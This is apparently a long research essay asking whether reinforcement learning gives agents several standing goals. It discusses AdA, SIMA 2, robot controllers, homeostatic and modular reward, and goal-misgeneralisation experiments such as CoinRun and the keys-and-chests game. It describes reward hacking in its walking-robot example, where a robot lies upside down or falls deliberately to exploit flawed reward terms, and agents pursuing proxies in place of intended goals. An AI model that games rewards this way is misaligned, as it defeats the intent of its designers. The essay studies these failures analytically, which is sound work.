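DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to find out how its world worked. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a new version of XLand with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and rules that the designers could hide from the player. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. If that rule is hidden, an agent that needs a purple cube has to discover it by experimenting.

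AdA gets several tries at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory between tries, though its surroundings reset. Reinforcement learning on a vast number of such tasks trained the network to experiment in early tries and use what it found in later ones. The weights stay fixed during testing, so all the improvement comes from memory. AdA adapted to unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. Standard recurrent networks, which have a less capable memory, couldn't do this.

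AdA adds the ability to use new information to revise how it pursues its goal, but the goal itself is still given as an input. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also receives its previous reward as an input. In training, it was rewarded if and only if it satisfied the stated goal, so the two inputs never conflicted. An experimenter could create a conflict by telling AdA to produce a purple cube and rewarding it for a black one. If it kept making purple cubes, it would be following the stated goal. Switching to black cubes would look more like reward-seeking, although AdA might only have inferred that the stated goal now meant something else.

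### Imitation and reward in SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 follows instructions in everyday language in commercial video games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky, using the screen, keyboard and mouse as a person would. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), its developers started with the already trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose AI model, and first trained it by imitation. Most of the game data was recorded human play paired with instructions. A smaller set added reasoning and dialogue that the larger Gemini Pro had written to fit successful play.

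The developers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. The agent got reward for completing the tasks or for correctly answering questions about what it saw. Some tasks had extra rewards for following instructions more closely. The developers used only the training games for this stage and kept other games for testing.

In the training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. In Minecraft, which was new to both agents, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories and SIMA 1 in two. In the other main test, the 2024 Viking survival game ASKA, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. For comparison, people who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of ASKA tasks at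 their first attempt. The developers caution against reading too much into this comparison, since people tended to fail by running out of time and the agent by exploring badly.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from reward. Without any game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and Gemini Pro 7.0%, so general knowledge was not enough. But the game training included both imitation and reward. The only separate scores for the two stages are on coding, mathematics and science tests, which measure how much of Gemini's original ability survived. SIMA 1 isn't a suitable baseline, because it lacked Gemini's knowledge of the world as well as the reward training. To isolate the effect of reward, the developers would have to compare SIMA 2's performance in the games with that of a copy whose training stopped after imitation.

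A further experiment used no human demonstrations. One Gemini model set tasks in ASKA, and SIMA 2 attempted them. Another Gemini model watched video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. The original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list. After several rounds of this training, the agent succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players.

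The same kind of scorer both trained and graded the agent, so some of the gain could reflect the scorer's biases. A more convincing result came after Gemini also chose the practice tasks. A person guided the improved agent through the opening of ASKA, and it built a shelter within an hour, which the original agent never managed. Practice also carried over between environments generated by the model Genie 3. After training on city scenes, SIMA 2 improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes.

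### Robots

Robots can now accept a reward function as an instruction. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes a controller that can be told to make a simulated humanoid copy a motion, reach a pose or maximise a reward, without further training. It performs about as well as methods trained for each task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies this approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

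Both use forward-backward models, which learn in advance where each of a large family of policies tends to lead, so they don't need retraining when the reward changes. As a simplified example, suppose one policy would keep the robot crouching for 8 of the next 10 seconds and standing for 2, and another would keep it crouching for 3 and standing for 7. If the reward is 1 for each second of crouching, the first policy is better, scoring 8 against 3. If someone changes the reward to 1 for each second of standing, the second is better, scoring 7 against 2. The change doesn't affect the robot's predictions of what each policy would do, so it only has to recalculate the scores.

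The user can also combine rewards. If crouching earns 1 point per second and standing earns 2, the second policy scores higher, by 17 to 12. This robot can weigh two outcomes against each other, which an XLand agent never has to do, and the user can change either weight separately. It still falls short of multi-goal structure, because the user supplies both the outcomes and the weights. Lasting goals are more likely to come from whatever training rewards regardless of the prompt. BFM-Zero's training did include rewards beyond those in the prompts, and robot rewards often include many weighted terms for qualities such as balance and smooth movement.

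Robots that do household tasks usually learn by imitation first. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. It typically builds on a network already trained on images and text, and then learns to copy human demonstrations. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that imitation alone limits a robot to the quality of its demonstrations, while reinforcement learning can improve it beyond that level.

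One example is RECAP, a method described in *π\*0.6* (2025). Training starts with demonstrations of many tasks and adds a value function. The policy also receives a label for whether an action was better than expected. For example, if a robot has a 60% chance of folding a shirt successfully and a tug at the sleeve raises this to 75%, the tug gets a positive label. When the robot is at work, its operators always supply the positive label, so the instruction to do the task well is also part of the input.

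The 2026 review reports that RECAP raised success at folding laundry from 60% to over 90%. However, it describes RECAP as a simpler method that keeps successful attempts and discards failures, so its account may be wrong in some details. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports an even larger gain for an earlier model, π0, from about 20% to nearly 100% with 10,000 samples of experience. It also says that most such work is still done in simulation or simplified settings, because real robots learn slowly and can damage things while exploring.

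Learned simulators may help with this. *VLAW* (2026) presents a method in which a robot's policy and its model of the world improve each other, although its tests covered only five task categories.

In all of these household systems, reward made the robot better at tasks it had already started to learn from people. Success rates like these measure competence. A robot could improve from 60% to 90% at folding shirts on request without acquiring any interest in folded shirts, and these measurements wouldn't show whether it had acquired one.

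### Agents that set their own goals

In standard multi-goal training, engineers choose the goals and write the rewards. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that do both themselves. An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates goals, picks one, pursues it and judges its own success. It needs a compact description of each goal and a function that measures progress towards it.

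An agent might choose to practise whichever goal it is improving at fastest. Suppose its success rate has recently risen from 20% to 40% at stacking blocks and from 90% to 91% at pushing a ball, and it has never touched the ceiling. It would practise stacking until its success rate levelled off, then switch to another goal.

This agent revises its current goal in response to its own progress, without instruction. But its rule for choosing goals stays the same, and that rule is the closest thing it has to a standing goal. If a programmer wrote the rule, the agent's independence comes from the program and not from reinforcement learning. Colas and colleagues point out that engineers can often turn an ordinary goal-conditioned agent into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside it. Whether SIMA 2 sets its own goals likewise depends on which parts we count as the agent. Its three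 Gemini-based models together set their own tasks, but the one that plays the game receives instructions just as it would from a person.

An agent with only one goal can also seem to have a second goal of exploring. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent with a single hard goal and no external reward. The agent learns a numerical representation of each state and heads for states whose representations resemble the goal's. When it searches an area without finding the goal, training makes the representations of that area less like the goal's, and the agent goes elsewhere. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more attractive to it.

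This whole pattern follows from one goal and changing estimates of where that goal is, though an observer might easily conclude that the agent values novelty. Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a small maze with a simplified version of the algorithm that had no neural network. In earlier robot experiments, agents trained with the same algorithm learned several manipulation skills before they ever reached their goal, so a wide range of skills isn't evidence of several goals either.

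### Behaviour without an instruction

The simplest way to look for standing goals in these agents would be to withhold the instruction, but training can interfere with that test. SIMA 2's training data includes examples in which the agent stays still after completing a task, and some of its evaluations limit how much it may do afterwards. If SIMA 2 stands still when it has no instruction, it may only have learned to wait.

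Vague instructions would be more informative. If someone tells the agent to fetch "something useful" and puts wood and stone at equal distances, it has to choose between them. Experimenters could then vary the distances and amounts, as with the farm robot's eggs and weeds. XLand's goals suit this test well because "hold a purple sphere or hold a yellow sphere" rewards both choices equally. A steady preference for purple, even when purple takes longer to reach, would have to come from the agent.

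An instruction can also last long enough to look like a standing goal. In one demonstration, a user told SIMA 2, working with Gemini Pro, to do the opposite of whatever it was told next. It went left when told to go right, and it reversed several later instructions too. The rule was stored in the system's record of the conversation, not in its weights, so a fresh copy without that record would go right.

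Training might well produce a standing goal of following instructions, because every task rewards doing so, whatever its particular goal. Training on different kinds of task would strengthen a general motive to earn reward in the same way. However, an agent could also respond to instructions without caring whether it gets any, much as a calculator responds to its keys. Experimenters could distinguish these cases by hiding the instruction behind a door. An agent with a goal of following instructions should go and read it, and should find a new route if they block the usual one. The test requires that training never rewarded opening doors to find instructions, or the agent might have learned that as another task.

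## Agents and animals with several sources of reward

Designers who train a robot to walk want speed, balance, low energy use and smooth movement. They usually write a reward term for each and add the terms up. They don't tell the robot which demand comes first, so it has to learn any trade-off during training.

### The weights in a walking robot's reward

Imagine a four-legged robot that earns this reward every second:

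$$R = 2 \times \text{speed} - w \times \text{energy} - \text{jolts} - \text{tilt}$$

The designers can adjust w, the weight on energy use. The table gives invented measurements for three behaviors and the reward each earns at three values of w.

| Behaviour | Speed (m/s) | Energy (hundreds of watts) | Jolts | Tilt | w = 0.5 | w = 1.2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.24 | −0.60 |
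| Walking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.34 | −1.10 |
| Trotting | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.10 | −3.50 |

A robot that learns to maximise this reward will trot at the lowest setting, walk at the middle one and stand still at the highest. But if the episode ends when the robot falls, throwing itself to the ground is better than standing at the highest setting. Standing for 20 seconds earns −12, while falling in the first second loses almost nothing.

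Adding a term can also create a loophole and lead to reward hacking, even when each term looks sensible on its own. Suppose the robot shuffles, so the designers add 1 point per second for each foot off the ground. Trotting keeps two feet up on average, so with w = 0.5 it now earns 3.5 points per second. If the robot lies on its back with the motors off, all four feet are up. If the program also measures tilt by the sine of the body's angle, upside down counts as level, and the robot earns 4 points per second.

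The training algorithm uses only the total reward, so a robot that trots efficiently doesn't necessarily have a separate concern for energy. To test whether it does, experimenters could freeze the network and stiffen the knees so that trotting takes twice as much energy and walking takes no more than before. With w = 0.5, the original reward would then be 0.9 for walking and 0.5 for trotting. A robot that senses the strain and slows down may be weighing energy against speed, while one that keeps trotting has probably just learned an efficient gait.

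### Evolving the weights

Designers can also let an automatic search choose the weights. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also "tag" opponents to send them back to their base.

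A win or loss gives very little feedback on thousands of actions, and an agent trained on that alone learned nothing. But the game also awards points for events such as picking up a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own weights for converting the points from thirteen kinds of event into rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusted each agent's network to earn more of this reward. Meanwhile, a slower evolutionary process replaced agents that seldom won with copies of better ones and altered the copies, including their reward weights.

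On maps that were new to everyone, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players. Two professional game testers practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents and won only 25% of games. An agent with hand-tuned rewards stopped improving at a lower level, although it also lacked other parts of the method.

The weights changed substantially over about 450,000 games. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag both doubled. Towards the end of training, the agents spent more time defending their base, as one would expect from the larger penalty. But their opponents were also improving, which could have made defence more worthwhile. To help separate these explanations, one could double the penalty in one copy of an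 agent, leave another copy unchanged, and train both against the same opponents.

This is revision by further training, carried out by a program outside the network. The agent never considers whether it values flags too highly. The evolutionary process also judges every set of reward weights by how often the agent wins, so all thirteen rewards are there because they help it win. An agent trained on them might still come to value tagging for its own sake. Experimenters could test this by freezing the network and changing the rules so that tagged players return instantly and tagging no longer helps. If the agent had time to notice the change and still went out of its way to tag players, tagging would be either a standing goal or a habit.

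### Reward as the reduction of a drive

Engineers can choose a reward function, but an animal's has to come from somewhere else. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the needs of the body. Each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set level. They define drive as a measure of how far the body is from all its set levels together:

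$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n}$$

Here $h_i$ is the present level of quantity i and $h_i^*$ is its set level. The exponents n and m control how steeply drive rises as the body gets further from these levels. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose food is the only need, its set level is 10, and n is 4 and m is 2. Drive is then the square of the distance from 10. A meal that adds 2 units has these rewards:

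| Food level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (hungry) | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 9 (nearly full) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 (full) | 0 | 4 | −4 |

A meal worth 20 to a hungry agent is worth nothing to one that is nearly full and is unpleasant for one that is already full. Some earlier models multiplied meal size by hunger level, so a bigger meal was always better for a hungry animal. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a large enough meal can overshoot the set level and become a punishment.

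One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the agent with a food level of 4 is also 8 units short of water, its drive is √(6⁴ + 8⁴), or about 73.4. The meal reduces this drive to 66.0, so eating it now earns only about 7.5, while two units of water would earn 22.5. This fits evidence that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus, and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

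The agent's priorities therefore change with its internal state, even though the reward is a single number and its formula never changes. The designer, or evolution, has to supply the set levels and the exponents. A network trained on this reward must also receive information about the agent's food and water levels, or it can't learn when to prefer food and when to prefer water.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward amounts to staying close to the set levels, provided that the agent discounts the future. In discrete steps, where $D_t$ is the drive at step t, most of the terms in the discounted total cancel:

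$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change its starting drive, $D_0$, so it can only raise its total reward by keeping later drives low. Suppose it starts with a drive of 16. It could reduce the drive straight to 0 and keep it there, or let it rise to 36 first and then reduce it to 0. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 16 and the detour 12.4. Without discounting, both earn 16, and the agent would have no reason to avoid a dangerous detour if it recovered in the end.

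Because reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account, such an agent can act before a need arises. In one animal experiment, a cue came before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. When the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. A simple thermostat couldn't, because the temperature is still normal when the cue comes.

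Animals seem to estimate the benefit of food and water from taste, which complicates the theory. Thirsty animals learned to peck a new key that put water in their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Relying on taste allows an error like the one in the robot's tilt term. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 6 in the example above, a full agent gets −4 + 6 = 2 for eating another 2 units. It would get −12 + 6 = −6 for the next 2, so it stops at 12. Their simulated agent likewise settled above its set level and ate more in total.

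### Behaviour that drives can produce

Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that in the 2014 version of the theory, the body doesn't change when the agent does nothing. An agent could therefore reach its set levels once and never need to act again. To fix this, they let the internal state change continuously. They also made a very tired agent rest. Their simulated agent had to learn how its body worked while finding its way around, and it learned behavior that helped it survive.

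Agents can then learn to move without being rewarded for movement itself. The walking robot's reward included a term for speed, but *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies because they needed to reach food. It also reports that the approach has scaled up to agents with camera images and continuous movements, and works on real robots.

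Behaviour can become more complicated when the body's variables affect one another. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever. An infection disturbs the immune system, and a higher temperature helps the body fight it, so the quickest way back to overall health may take the temperature further from its set level for a while. An observer who saw only the rise might conclude that the agent had acquired a goal of being hot. Similarly, an agent that walks, forages and rests could be doing all three to keep one quantity low.

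A harder question is whether an agent comes to care about something outside its own reward. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests a simple case in which one simulated agent has food and its partner depends on it to share. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent with the food can either eat it or pass it to its partner, and the episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

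When the agent's drive depended only on its own energy, it rarely shared. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no difference. It did learn to share when the experimenters added half of its partner's drive to its own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

In this experiment, drive is 0.05 in the high state and 3.00 in the low state. If both agents are low, eating reduces the combined drive by about 2.9 and sharing reduces it by about 1.5, so eating first is better. If only the partner is low, eating only avoids a 10% risk of becoming hungry, so sharing is better. Agents that had the combined drive but couldn't observe their partner passed food very often, in case the partner needed it. Agents that could observe their partner learned to pass food mainly when the partner needed it.

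Multi-goal structure requires this kind of trade-off, but the experimenters wrote the second concern into the reward. The selfish agents also had no incentive to help, since eating was always at least as good for their own energy. Information about another's need didn't lead to concern for it here, but the experiment didn't test what would happen if helping had usually increased an agent's own reward in training and then stopped doing so.

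### One network or one module per drive

Every agent so far in this section combines its rewards before learning from them. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares this with keeping the drives separate until the agent chooses an action.

The agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and had an internal level for each resource. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step, so an agent that stayed at one resource would run low on the others. An agent could see the nine squares around it and its own four levels, and it had 30,000 steps to learn.

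The single-network agent used deep Q-learning on the combined drive-reduction reward. The modular agent had four networks, which received the same observations as the single network. Each was rewarded for only one of the levels and estimated how good each move would be for that level. The agent added up the four estimates for each move and usually took the move with the highest total. For example, if the food network's estimates are 3 for left and 1 for right, and the water network's are 0 and 4, the totals from these two networks are 3 for left and 5 for right. If the other two networks rate both moves equally, the agent will usually go right.

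Dulberg and colleagues found that the modular agent needed less random exploration, learned faster and coped better with a disturbance. Agents of this kind normally begin with a period of random moves to find out what is available. The single network improved as this period grew longer. The modular agent matched or outperformed the best single networks with almost no random moves. A likely reason is that when the water module determines the agent's moves, the food module is exposed to places that seeking food alone wouldn't have led the agent to.

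The modular agent also brought its levels under control sooner than the single network, which overshot the set levels at first. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels fairly steady, but the single network's levels drifted and didn't clearly recover.

In some respects the comparison was fair to the single network. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the modules had no advantage in total size. Dulberg and colleagues also gave both agents the discount factor that worked best for the single network, 0.5.

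The rewards, however, were not equivalent, and this affects the result with the fixed level. The formula had exponents of 4 and 2, as in the food example. A module that closed a gap of one unit in its own level earned 1² − 0² = 1, whatever the other levels were. For the single network, the level fixed at 20 was 15 units too high, so closing the same gap earned

$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002$$

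This is an extreme form of the competition between needs described earlier. The fixed level earned no reward, but it made every other need count for very little in the single network's reward. Some of the modular agent's robustness may therefore come from its reward rather than from having separate modules. A better test would train the single network on the plain sum of the four module rewards. This objection applies less to the results on exploration and speed of learning, because no level was stuck at an extreme value there, though the two agents' rewards still differed.

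A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to, coped better with changing conditions, and controlled their levels better as the number of needs increased. The group attributes these benefits to exploration and to more efficient internal representations.

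Adding up the modules' estimates can also lead to bad decisions. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2025) shows this with an example involving two juices. The amounts below reproduce the totals in that example. Going left leads to a choice between 7 units of juice 1 and 3 of juice 2. Going right leads to a choice between 1 unit of juice 1 and 9 of juice 2. With a weight of one half on each juice, the best result on the left is worth 3.5 and the best on the right is worth 4.5, so the agent should go right.

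But the juice 1 module's estimates are based on the agent choosing juice 1 at the next step, and the juice 2 module's are based on it choosing juice 2. On the left, the estimates are 7 for juice 1 and 3 for juice 2, and on the right they are 1 and 9. Both pairs have a weighted total of 5, so the agent has no preference between left and right. Each estimate would be correct if its module controlled the agent, but the sum counts two drinks when the agent can have only one.

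Mahajan and Seymour address this by penalising each module for departing from a default behaviour, which softens the assumption that the next choice will be perfect. For one way of combining the rewards, the modules' values then combine into exactly the right value for the whole agent. Mahajan and Seymour also simulated modules that learn the value of whatever the agent currently does. When priorities changed, the value of juice 1 became distorted while the agent was pursuing juice 2, so the agent couldn't switch back smoothly. Their own method avoided this problem.

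A modular agent comes close to satisfying Sternberg's criterion by design. Someone could multiply the water module's estimates by zero, and the agent would stop seeking water without valuing food any less. That makes its priorities easy to revise from outside. But the programmer chose the four modules and their goals, and learning supplied only the estimates.

### The argument from people and animals

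The most natural argument that reward can produce many revisable goals is that it seems to have done so in humans. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, much as a reinforcement learning algorithm does. People learn partly in this way, and they come to care about their children, chess and the state of the roads. Shard theory draws much of its inspiration from the human case.

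The argument shows that a learner with rewards can have many goals, but it is less convincing as evidence about a network that learns from a single number, because animals start life with several reward mechanisms. According to Keramati and Gutkin's review of the biology, the hunger hormone ghrelin increases the activity of dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin, which signal that the body has energy, reduce it. Hamidi and Deacon cite recent work on several separate pathways that carry information about the body's state to the dopamine system.

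The dopamine signal isn't uniform either. Mahajan and Seymour cite evidence that dopamine circuits with different targets may handle different rewards, such as food and water, and that some may handle threats instead. Researchers disagree over whether dopamine in one brain region, the tail of the striatum, reflects unexpected threats or unexpected actions. Individual dopamine neurons also respond to errors about particular features, according to research that Hamidi and Deacon cite.

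Separate reward signals give an animal the same advantage that vector rewards give an artificial agent. If a bush has both berries and thorns, an animal that has learned about each separately can avoid the bush as soon as it is no longer hungry, without having to visit the bush again first.

Laboratory experiments may make animal reward look simpler than it is. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), describe how researchers keep a monkey thirsty and reward it with water. The volume of water is a good measure of reward while the monkey is thirsty. It would stop being one once the monkey has had enough, but researchers usually end the session at that point. In nature, there is also no experimenter to assign rewards. An animal tastes an apple, and its brain has to work out how much that taste is worth.

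Juechems and Summerfield think people extend this system by learning new set levels. Someone might have a desired level of financial security, moral worth or professional status, and act to reduce whichever gap between their actual and desired levels is most pressing. This would be a form of learned multiplicity, since people aren't born with these set levels. The proposal would explain why people work so hard to finish a puzzle when finishing it is the only reward. But it doesn't fully explain how learning produces a new set level or determines where that level lies.

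de Font-Reaulx presses this point against the general view that reward consists in achieving one's goals. If people acquire new ultimate goals by learning, something must already count as success for that learning, and that is the job the goals were supposed to do. He also rejects the opposite view, that people ultimately want only inborn reward signals such as those from food and sex. On that view, science and love would be roundabout ways of getting these signals, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced them.

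He proposes instead that a reward signal is evidence about how valuable something is. He compares it to vision, in which we use signals from the retina to judge how far away a tree is, although we are interested in the tree and not in our retinas. The mind estimates a hidden quantity that he calls basic value and revises its estimates as evidence arrives.

This can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that a new hobby is worthwhile. A worthwhile hobby would give her a pleasant afternoon 80% of the time and a worthless one 40% of the time. After one pleasant afternoon, her estimate rises to

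$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If she then learns that her coffee contained a drug that makes any afternoon pleasant, the evidence no longer counts and her estimate returns to one half. REINFORCE, the algorithm described at the beginning, can't make this correction because its update depends on the size of the return, not its source. A network trained with REINFORCE might learn to discount suspicious rewards, but it would have to learn this as a separate skill.

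De Font-Reaulx's proposal explains how people can revise their motives by reflection, but it gives every motive the same aim, which is to track expected basic value. A person's love of chess and love of her children would then be two estimates of one quantity. Each can change separately when she learns something new about chess or her children, but a farm robot with only one goal can also change its beliefs about eggs and weeds separately. So even if people are reward learners, it doesn't follow that reward learning has given them several ultimate goals.

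His view is one of several competing philosophical proposals. He also has to explain why people keep scrolling through their phones when they know the pleasure is misleading. He replies that we regard this as a fault and can resist it on reflection. He accepts that learning goes wrong if the signals are consistently misleading, as when sweetness is used as a sign of healthy food. Keramati and Gutkin's overeating agent fails in the same way.

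### Goals that were built in and goals that were learned

Animals' basic drives come from evolution, much as the reward weights of the Capture the Flag agents came from an evolutionary process. Hunger and thirst are therefore poor examples of learned goals. Better examples are things like money, which come to matter during an animal's life without a reward channel of their own.

Even money is an ambiguous case. Keramati and Gutkin say that money appeals to people because it predicts things that satisfy needs, and reinforcement learning passes value back from those things to whatever predicts them. On this account, money is a means. It would become a standing goal only if people still wanted it after learning that it no longer bought anything, and even then the wanting might just be a habit. A collector who pays more than face value for withdrawn banknotes is a more convincing example of a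 standing goal, because he adjusts his plans to get them and knows that no shop will take them.

The human case therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that learning can add goals to a creature that already has several, but much less to the claim that learning can produce several goals from a single reward number. No person has ever started with only a single reward number.

An experiment on artificial agents could separate these claims. Researchers could train a single network with no modules on the sum of the rewards for four needs, then freeze it. They could set its food level to full, changing nothing else and using only levels familiar from training, and offer it new choices between the other three resources. If it stopped seeking food but kept the same trade-offs among the others, and if this held for each need in turn, the network would have learned a separation that nobody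 built into its architecture. To test whether it could also acquire a new goal, they could add a token that reliably leads to all four resources in training, then make the token useless and measure how far the network would still go to get it.

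## Which goals an agent carries into new situations

Researchers have already run simpler experiments of this kind, including several on goal misgeneralisation besides the one with the mouse and the corner.

### Coins, keys and shields

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, they put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

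When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Even agents that had only found coins at the end of training levels missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so they may have been weakly attracted to it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found no clear sign of such an attraction. Their agents got nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. When the researchers spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

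It is less clear what the original agent was pursuing. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, together with a critic, which estimates the return. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and a coin made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, so the actor and the critic had learned different things. This doesn't give the agent two goals, because the critic doesn't affect its moves after training. "Keep moving right" is barely an outcome, so the actor may only have had a skilful habit.

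In another game, the agent pursued a means to its reward even when doing so no longer helped. It was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

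Shah and colleagues describe a case that looks more like a conflict between two goals. Their agent moved around a grid, where it received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and -1 each time it collided with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which earned no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and then on apples. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and they ended up with fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. The behaviour of the agents trained on 25-step episodes was somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present, so they seem to have learned roughly what to collect but not how to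 weigh shields against apples correctly.

A third agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, it could sometimes follow a partner that knew the order. Shah and colleagues then gave it a partner that always visited them in the wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it received its past rewards as an input and could in principle have noticed they were negative. This is reasonable evidence that the agent wasn't seeking reward. Reward training had given it no practice in abandoning a partner because of a bad score. Nobody designed this example to fail, unlike most of the others, so it is better evidence of how often such failures occur.

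### Preferences between pairs of objects

Each of these experiments tested agents in only one or two new situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young tested hundreds of agents on hundreds of choices, aiming to predict an agent's preferences from its whole training history. Their mazes are 8 by 8 squares. In training, each maze has a goal object that is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step, and the episode ends after 200 steps if it hasn't reached the object.

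They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then copied each agent and trained each copy on one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. Their main analysis covers all 108 agents. For a second analysis, they added distractors (objects that give no reward) and trained 190 more agents, bringing the total to 298.

They then tested the 108 agents on pairs of objects. The agents had never had to choose between objects before. Some objects were also not on any agent's list of goals, because the tests added the colour green and two extra shapes. The tests used 24 objects, which made 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

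Nothing in training required these choices to make sense together, so an agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave every object an Elo score. The probability that an agent chooses A over B is then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

where V is an object's score. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of being chosen and a lead of 200 means 76%. If an agent's score for red crosses is 100 above its score for red rings, and red rings are 200 above red pluses, the formula predicts that it will choose the cross over the plus 85% of the time.

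The scores also have to account for episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Suppose an agent reaches a ring in 60 episodes, a plus in 30 and neither in 10. This counts as three contests, in which the ring beats the plus 67% of the time and "no goal" 86% of the time, and the plus beats "no goal" 75% of the time. "No goal" gets a score of zero, so a negative score means the agent mostly doesn't pursue that object.

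Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of cases. So 24 scores summarise 276 choices fairly well, and these agents had something like a consistent ranking of objects, most of which had never been their goals.

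### How one stage of training affects the next

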